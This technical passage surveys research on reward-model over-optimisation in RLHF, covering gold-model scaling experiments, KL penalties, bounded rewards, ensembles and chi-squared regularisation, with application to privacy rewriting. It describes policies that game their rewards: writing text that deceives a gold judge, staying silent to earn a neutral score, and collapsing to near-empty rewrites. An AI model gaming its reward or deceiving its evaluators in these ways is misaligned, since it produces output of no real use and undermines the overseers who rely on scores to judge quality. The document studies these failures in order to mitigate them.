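Kassem chose when to stop training by weighing dissimilarity against perplexity, two automatic scores that can both misjudge a text. A sounder choice requires measuring the goal itself repeatedly as the policy moves away from the reference. For most tasks, that means collecting thousands of human judgements at dozens of checkpoints, which would be expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth, which let them compute the gap between the proxy and the goal.

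### The gold-model experiment

The "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to the same prompts, and in each pair the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model.

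The experiments used PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs, and *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It samples $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger $n$ means harder optimisation. The selected answers have a KL divergence from the policy's usual answers of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1000$.

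One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Choosing among 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. So the gold model is not very reliable on riddles either, and results for single prompts are erratic, with smooth curves appearing only in averages over many prompts.

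### Where the gold score peaks

Averaged in this way, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

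The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain from moving away from the initial policy, and $\beta$ is the rate at which that gain diminishes. This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

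The peaks follow by setting the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

After peaking, the best-of-n curve falls back to the initial policy's score at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at $e \approx 2.72$ times its own peak distance.

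Two examples with invented values illustrate this. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, reinforcement learning reaches its highest gold score, 1.79, at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20. By a KL divergence of about 148, the gold score has lost its entire gain, even though the proxy score is higher than ever.

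In the real runs, too, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score. Best-of-n only selects among outputs the policy already produces, whereas each PPO step builds on the previous one and moves the policy further from where it started. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimised. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, and PPO reaches a somewhat higher gold score before it falls.

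They also connect the constants to the Goodhart variants. Regressional error makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and extremal error accounts for most of the $\beta$ term.

### The size of the proxy and the amount of data

Under PPO, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on $\beta$, so a small drop in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

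More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

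*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the effect of the amount of data, for which the original experiment found no clean law. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons $M$ ranges from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score a proxy can deliver grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. This 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55.

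For the smallest proxy, this formula explains 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ explains 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

They also prove a limit for a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of gold scores and $p$ the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, then no policy can gain more than

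$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

While $K$ is the smaller term, the limit grows with $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the straight early part of the best-of-n curve. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers by the exponential of their scores, and left trained policies to future work.

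### A KL penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but their gold scores were not measurably higher.

During training, the policy moves along the gold curve. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows steadily and the policy passes the peak, after which its gold score falls. With a penalty, the policy slows and stops where the gain in proxy score no longer outweighs the penalty for further divergence. In these experiments, it stopped on the same curve, so stopping the unpenalised run at that distance would have produced an equally good policy.

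The proxy score is probably higher because the penalty discourages changes that increase KL without raising the reward. The policy therefore gets a higher proxy score at the same KL distance, but the gain comes from the proxy's errors. A designer who sees only the proxy score would mistake this for progress. The proxy score also doesn't help in choosing the penalty, because it rises on both sides of the gold score's peak.

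Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO's clipping already slows the policy's movement, and they could not explain why that slowing seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did. (What the penalty can guarantee in theory is a separate matter.)

Later experiments give conflicting evidence on how far the finding extends. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy over-optimised its reward at every setting. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, on Llama 2 7B, stopping a run when a detector flagged reward hacking gave better results than a KL penalty, because the penalty also limits useful learning.

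The best evidence on the other side comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with a variant of GRPO and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the models' answers with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2 per cent of comparisons without a penalty and 52.8 per cent with one. Both runs used early stopping, so the two figures should have been about equal if the penalty did nothing more than early stopping does. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength. They also ran the full procedure only once at this size, but the penalty helped at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters too, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

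Their own method did better still, at 59.2 per cent. It drops the KL penalty and instead penalises the policy for large gradients, which steers training away from narrow spikes in the reward, where a slight change to the text would lose most of the score. Such a spike is more likely to be an error in the proxy than a real peak in quality. The method does not protect against a broad region that the proxy scores too high, and a privacy score that ignores paraphrase may well have such a region.

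### Whether newer models behave the same way

The gold score has also risen and then fallen in experiments with much larger models. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. With judges that gave a score directly, every policy eventually scored high with its own judge but low with the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak, as larger proxies had in 2022.

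For policies trained on judges that reasoned before scoring, gold scores instead rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps and stayed high. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that these policies had learned to write text that deceived the gold judge too. The gold score was correct by definition in the 2022 experiment, but here it was meant to represent quality, so the gold judge was itself a proxy with flaws that a policy could exploit.

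Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how a judge will perform as a reward. The 2022 experiment gave weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found otherwise in creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly, yet training against the direct judges produced the higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2 per cent accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 per cent.

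Raychev and colleagues used an online form of DPO, in which the judge ranks fresh pairs of texts throughout training. Their gold judge was also a direct judge, which may have biased it towards policies trained with direct judges, and a second judge showed no clear difference between the two groups of policies. The result still matters for choosing a training attacker in privacy work, because a model's accuracy at identifying people in the original texts is a poor guide to how it will handle the rewrites that a policy produces after thousands of updates.

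Recent work therefore supports the shape of the curves more than it supports the formula $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, because the 2026 experiments used GRPO, online DPO or best-of-n and did not refit the formula to PPO.

### Retraining the proxy

If the proxy fails because the policy's answers have drifted away from its training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current answers and train the proxy again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unchanged. Adding up the rounds gives

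$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with PPO, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 410 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, though for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third. Every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, perhaps because a proxy trained only on the latest answers can become worse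 at detecting earlier mistakes.

For privacy, this would mean retraining the attacker on the policy's latest rewrites. The labels would be easy to get, since the designer already knows who wrote each text.

### Bounded rewards

Other remedies change how the policy experiences the score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, observed that their PPO runs tended to go wrong once the proxy score passed a certain level, around 6 on their scale. Their method passes the score through $\sigma$, the S-shaped function in the DPO loss:

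$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy score of the policy's answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ that of a reference answer to the same prompt. In practice they average over several reference answers, though one is enough. When the two scores are equal, one more point of proxy score adds 0.23 to the reward. When the policy is already 6 points ahead, one more point adds less than 0.002, so there is little left to gain from exploiting the proxy further, and even a weak KL penalty can outweigh it.

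Gemma 2 2B was trained with PPO and scored by its length-corrected win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The table compares the policy after one epoch with the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

| Reward | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Win rate of the best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain proxy score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7 | 70.0 |
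| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Bounded score, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8 | 69.4 |

Plain PPO went from an excellent policy to a useless one within a single epoch. Shaping prevented the collapse but did not produce a better policy than stopping plain PPO at the right moment. Its advantage is a much longer period in which to stop with a good policy, and it kept working over two epochs, while weight averaging and rescaling did not. Fu and colleagues accept that a long enough run would still end in reward hacking. They saw no collapse with GRPO even without shaping, which they attribute to GRPO's lack of a value network.

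Bounding the reward leaves the order of the texts unchanged. If a row of question marks has the highest privacy score before shaping, it has the highest reward afterwards. Kassem's reward already had an upper limit of 100, but it rose at a constant rate, so the last few points of dissimilarity added as much reward as the first few. A curve that flattened at, say, 60 would have removed most of the incentive to go from a safe paraphrase to nonsense.

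### Ensembles

An *ensemble* scores each text with several reward models, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. The simplest kind uses the mean of the scores. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score, and *uncertainty-weighted optimisation* uses the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With attackers in place of reward models, worst-case optimisation would score a rewrite by the attacker that came closest to identifying the person.

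Results vary widely. Averaging the weights of five models, which takes less compute than running an ensemble, preserved most of the policy's quality in the table above. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on a summarisation task with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three models won only about 6 per cent of comparisons. Using larger reward models in the ensemble made no difference. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, won 60 per cent with a single reward model. Because the paper promotes a rival method, its ensemble figure may understate what careful tuning could achieve.

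Ensembles can disappoint because models trained on the same labels tend to make the same errors, and a text that fools all of them produces no disagreement to penalise. Three attackers that differ only in their random initial weights would probably all miss the same paraphrased clue. A privacy ensemble has a better chance of working if its members use different methods, for example one that looks at style, one that reasons about content and one that searches the web.

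### Constrained optimisation

A constraint replaces the instruction to maximise a score with a level to reach. For privacy, a designer could ask for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{utility}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{privacy}}] \ge c.$$

Training handles this by adjusting the weight on the privacy reward, raising it while the average is below $c$ and lowering it once the average is above. The pressure to hide more disappears when the policy meets the target, whereas it continues under a fixed weighted sum. Fu and colleagues credit Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) with using constraints to limit over-optimisation in RLHF, and their own work found that a simple ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking.

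Choosing $c$ is difficult because it must lie below the point at which the proxy stops tracking the goal, and finding that point requires measuring the goal itself. Even when the average meets the target, a minority of people can remain fully exposed.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) takes a related approach, steering the policy towards the kinds of answers covered by the reward model's training data. In a test with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B, plain PPO and worst-case optimisation both over-optimised a small proxy, while the policy trained with this restriction kept improving on both the proxy and gold scores.

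### What a privacy version would need

An equivalent experiment for privacy would train a policy against one attacker, then test its usefulness and its privacy against both that attacker and a held-out one. The tests would be run at evenly spaced values of $d$, such as at KL divergences of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Over-optimisation would be evident if the training attacker's performance kept falling while the held-out attacker's performance levelled off or began to rise, or while readers found the text less and less usable.

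Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and used one model as the reward and the other as the test. The two attackers in a privacy experiment should be more independent than those two models. If they share an architecture and a data source, they will share blind spots, and the curves will diverge later than they should. The held-out attacker should come from a different model family than the reward attacker and be at least as capable. It should also be allowed to train on the policy's rewrites, as a determined adversary would.

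Privacy is easier to measure than general helpfulness in one respect, because the author's name or age is on record and the experimenter can check an attacker's guess against it without a gold model. The experimenter cannot use that record to tell whether another attacker would have succeeded, or whether the rewrite is still true and worth reading.

Those questions call for human readers, especially since Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool a gold judge with 120 billion parameters. Some readers would try to identify the author or the attribute using ordinary search tools. Others would compare the rewrite with the original and mark what it had lost or invented. An experimenter needs about 1,400 independent readings per checkpoint, or some 7,000 for five checkpoints, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the readers' success rate from 30 to 35 per cent at the 5 per cent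 significance level. A design with fewer human readings would use the held-out attacker at every checkpoint and human readers at three: the reference policy, the apparent peak and a point well beyond it.

The same design could test the KL penalty by training with several KL coefficients, including zero, and comparing held-out results at equal KL divergence. If the results match, the penalty only has the same effect as early stopping, and the designer can use whichever is easier to control. If the penalised runs protect people's privacy better at the same divergence and usefulness, the penalty also changes what the policy learns.

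## What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The less likely the reference policy was to write a text, the more a KL penalty discourages the trained policy from favouring it. An invented example shows how far this protects against a flawed privacy score. Suppose the reference policy can respond to a blog post in only three ways: by copying it, rewriting it carefully or producing a near-empty text. The privacy reward doesn't measure whether meaning is preserved, so the near-empty text scores highest. The true value, which the designer cannot observe, counts both privacy and usefulness. The last two columns give the probabilities under the best policy for each $\beta$.

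| Rewrite | Reference probability | Privacy reward | True value | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.600 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.00001 |
| Careful rewrite | 0.399 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.876 | 0.118 |
| Near-empty text | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.882 |

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this as updating a prior on evidence. With $\beta = 0.2$, the multipliers are about 1.65, 20.1 and 148. The weights are then 0.989, 8.014 and 0.148, and dividing them by their sum, 9.152, gives the probabilities in the table. With $\beta = 0.05$, the multipliers are about 7.4, 163,000 and 485 million, and the near-empty text gets 88 per cent of the probability.

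The expected reward rises from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.55 and then 0.95. The expected true value rises from 0.34 to 0.62 and then falls to 0.08. It peaks at about 0.65, near $\beta = 0.14$. The KL costs, summed over the three texts in the order of the table, are

$$\beta = 0.2:\quad -0.185 + 0.688 + 0.045 \approx 0.55 \text{ nats}, \qquad \beta = 0.05:\quad -0.000 - 0.144 + 5.981 \approx 5.8 \text{ nats}.$$

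(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) Both policies are exactly optimal for their objectives. The policy with the weaker penalty exploits the score because the gain in score outweighs the penalty, not because optimisation failed.

A policy that always writes a text with reference probability $p$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats from the reference policy, which is 6.9 for the near-empty text. The penalty therefore rules out only texts that the reference policy could never write. For any other text, it subtracts a finite amount from the objective. Keeping the KL divergence small does limit the harm, because if true value lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that it cannot fall by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 1, which is the whole range and so guarantees nothing.

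### Heavy-tailed errors

The reward in the example is at most 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that much worse can happen when the score has no upper limit. The paper writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$.

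Their theorem assumes that the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, and that the score depends only on the finished text. Under these assumptions, for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of texts scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Since each of these texts scores more than $t$, the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL cost is at most about

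$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises, while the gain stays at $c$ or more. For example, with $c = 10$ and a tail of $1/t^3$, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at $t = 1000$ and 0.0003 nats at $t = 10^6$. With the light tail $e^{-t}$, it is about 10 nats at both values, so raising $t$ does not reduce it.

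If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model must have almost the same average true value. The policy in the proof then has an enormous reward but is no more useful than the reference model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow.

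They also prove that if $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The result depends on independence. If the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre texts, selecting hard on the score keeps picking mediocre texts with errors that happen to raise their scores.

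To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with the larger of the two. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The team also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored very highly. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold score fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in reward models depend on quality.

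### Bounded privacy rewards

The heavy-tail theorem does not apply directly to most privacy rewards, because they are bounded. The cosine similarity between two embeddings lies between −1 and 1, and an attacker's failure rate lies between 0 and 1. The theorem could apply to a reward that has no upper bound, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the attacker assigns to the right answer.

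The reassuring result does not apply either, because the error in the three-rewrite example depends strongly on quality. The score is almost right for the two common texts and wrong by a full point for the worthless one. A ceiling on the reward prevents the policy from earning unlimited reward while barely moving from the reference, but ordinary over-optimisation is still possible.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) produced a real counterpart of the near-empty text in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They used PPO to train a model to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as both the reference policy and the student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to matter once the policy found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the policy never improved. They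 therefore designed the policy with a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After those, Mixtral also gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 chose the 20-nat policy's transcripts over the untrained model's in only 11.3 per cent of comparisons.

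Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had an equal or higher share of silences, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. Similarly, when a rewriter deletes a whole post, most of the KL penalty comes from ending the output.

"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" argues that a KL penalty can fail to prevent unwanted behaviour because of the reference policy. A model trained to imitate people cannot be sure what they would never do, so it leaves some probability on behaviour that nobody showed it, especially simple behaviour. Reinforcement learning can increase that probability. The paper proposes using a pessimistic imitator instead, which assigns each action the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the demonstrator and asks for help when those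 models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator at scale.

### Distance in tokens and change of meaning

KL divergence depends on the probabilities of tokens, not on what they mean. Suppose a post includes the sentence "I live in Leeds", and at that point in the rewrite the reference policy gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 and "York" 0.05. A policy that always writes "York" there makes a false statement, and its KL divergence from the reference policy at that token is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ nats.

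Suppose another policy keeps every fact but makes 40 harmless changes to the author's style, choosing contractions, punctuation and synonyms that the reference would choose with probability 0.3. If the choices are independent, they add $40 \times \log(1/0.3) \approx 48$ nats of KL divergence, sixteen times as much as the falsehood adds.

This is a problem for authorship work, where the privacy reward favours exactly such a change of style. If the new style raises the reward by 0.5, that gain exceeds the KL penalty only when $\beta$ is below about 0.01. At that setting, the penalty for always writing the near-empty text from the example is only 0.07, so no single $\beta$ can permit the change of style and prevent the near-empty text. The actual KL from a new style may be well below 48 nats, because a language model that has written several sentences in one style assigns higher probability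 to more of the same. The penalty on style is also smaller if SFT has already taught the reference policy to vary style.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that accounts for how similar tokens are in meaning. If the reference policy answers "cat", KL divergence does not register that "kitten" is a smaller change than "table". The proposed penalty is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between tokens, with similar tokens lying close together. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 rated the resulting policy's output better than that of a policy trained with a KL penalty in 60.8 per cent of comparisons on summaries and 61.6 per cent on dialogue.

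The gain is less certain for privacy. A token-based distance would probably penalise synonyms less, which suits a change of style. It would also penalise replacing "Leeds" with "York" only slightly, because the names of two English cities occur in similar contexts. The two penalties also behaved alike in practice, with a correlation of 0.917 during training on summaries. Neither penalty can check whether a rewrite is still true, because neither compares it with the original post.

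### Correlated proxies and chi-squared divergence

Another approach still compares probabilities but penalises large departures much more heavily. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal on familiar behaviour. They call a score a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, here written $\kappa$, is positive on the reference policy's outputs. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

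In the three-rewrite example, the correlation $\kappa$ is 0.992, but the policy trained with $\beta = 0.05$ is still reward hacking by this definition, since its true value is 0.08 and the reference policy's is 0.34. The correlation can be near-perfect even when the optimum is much worse than the reference policy, because the near-empty text is too rare to affect the correlation much.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true value that uses the *chi-squared divergence*. For a policy that writes only texts the reference could also write,

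$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

Here $\Delta V$ and $\Delta r$ are the changes in expected true value and expected reward, and $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of true value and reward under the reference policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so making a rare text a thousand times as likely increases chi-squared far more than KL.

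In the example, the second policy's KL divergence is about eleven times the first's (5.8 against 0.55), but its chi-squared divergence is about 650 times as large (777 against 1.2). The formula guarantees a true value of at least 0.60 for the first policy and 0.08 for the second, close to the actual values of 0.62 and 0.08.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a related reason for using the chi-squared divergence by showing that it measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's texts carries over to another policy. If the score's squared error averages $e^2$ under the reference, its average absolute error under the new policy is at most $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. No such limit exists in terms of KL divergence alone.

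Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the reward minus $\sigma_r\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the example, the best policy under this objective produces the careful rewrite 98 per cent of the time and the near-empty text 2 per cent of the time. This policy has a true value of 0.69, which is higher than any KL penalty can achieve in the example.

That success depends on knowing $\kappa$, which requires rating a sample of the reference policy's texts for true value. A sample of 100 texts has about a 90% chance of containing no near-empty ones. In that case, the designer would see only copies and careful rewrites, whose rewards and true values lie on a straight line. The estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

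In experiments with language models, a chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. With each penalty at its best strength, the median true reward was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for an unpenalised policy. The chi-squared runs also varied less across five random seeds.

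The larger gains came from penalising differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in the actions it chooses. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalties on actions alone left patients slightly worse off than the reference policy did, regardless of the divergence used. Both penalties that included the situations reached brought large improvements. The two approaches are equivalent when a model writes a single reply, so this change cannot help a rewriter, though it might help an agent that holds long conversations or uses tools.

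Na and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty as a rival to their own method. Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty won 54.0 per cent of comparisons with KL-trained policies on summaries but only 34.4 per cent on dialogue. Na and colleagues applied the penalty token by token, so this was not an exact test of the theorem.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise three further objections. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. In their simulations, the network that estimated the divergence was undertrained, so some policies still reached situations that the reference policy never visits. Their method also optimises one fixed proxy, and its guarantee is weak if the true reward is the worst one consistent with the assumed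 correlation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng instead maximise the true reward in that worst case. Their objective, with the reward rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, is

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]^2}.$$

The subtraction under the root means that the penalty applies only to movement that the proxy's gain does not explain. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues across the simulations and in a language-model test. However, they acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing $\kappa$, which the designer must still supply.

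### How training code estimates KL

All these calculations assume that training applies the intended penalty, but training code can only use sampled texts to estimate the KL divergence. PPO subtracts a log-ratio from the reward, while GRPO includes an estimate in the training objective. Both are correct on average, but they can update the policy in different directions.

The divergence is an average over texts that the policy itself writes. Changing the weights therefore changes both the log-ratios and the mix of texts. When the estimate is part of the training objective, automatic differentiation captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the plain log-ratio then has no effect on average, and that GRPO's estimate penalises the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. For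 a choice among whole texts, the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

With the divergence reversed, $\lambda$ is about 1.0003 in the three-rewrite example with $\beta = 0.2$. The near-empty text has a probability of about 67 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent under the intended penalty, and the true value is 0.15 instead of 0.62. The reversed divergence averages over the reference policy's texts, so it mainly penalises making the reference policy's common texts rare and hardly penalises making a rare text common.

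The effect is probably smaller in real GRPO runs. GRPO applies its estimate token by token to texts the policy writes, which does not exactly match the formula. Tang and Munos found that the two versions gave similar results when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and the model stayed close to its reference. They saw a clear difference when they trained a small model to imitate a much larger one, with a large divergence at the start.

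Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Place | Gradient of the intended KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward, as in PPO | Correct on average | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Training objective | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| GRPO's estimate | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
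| GRPO's estimate | Training objective, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

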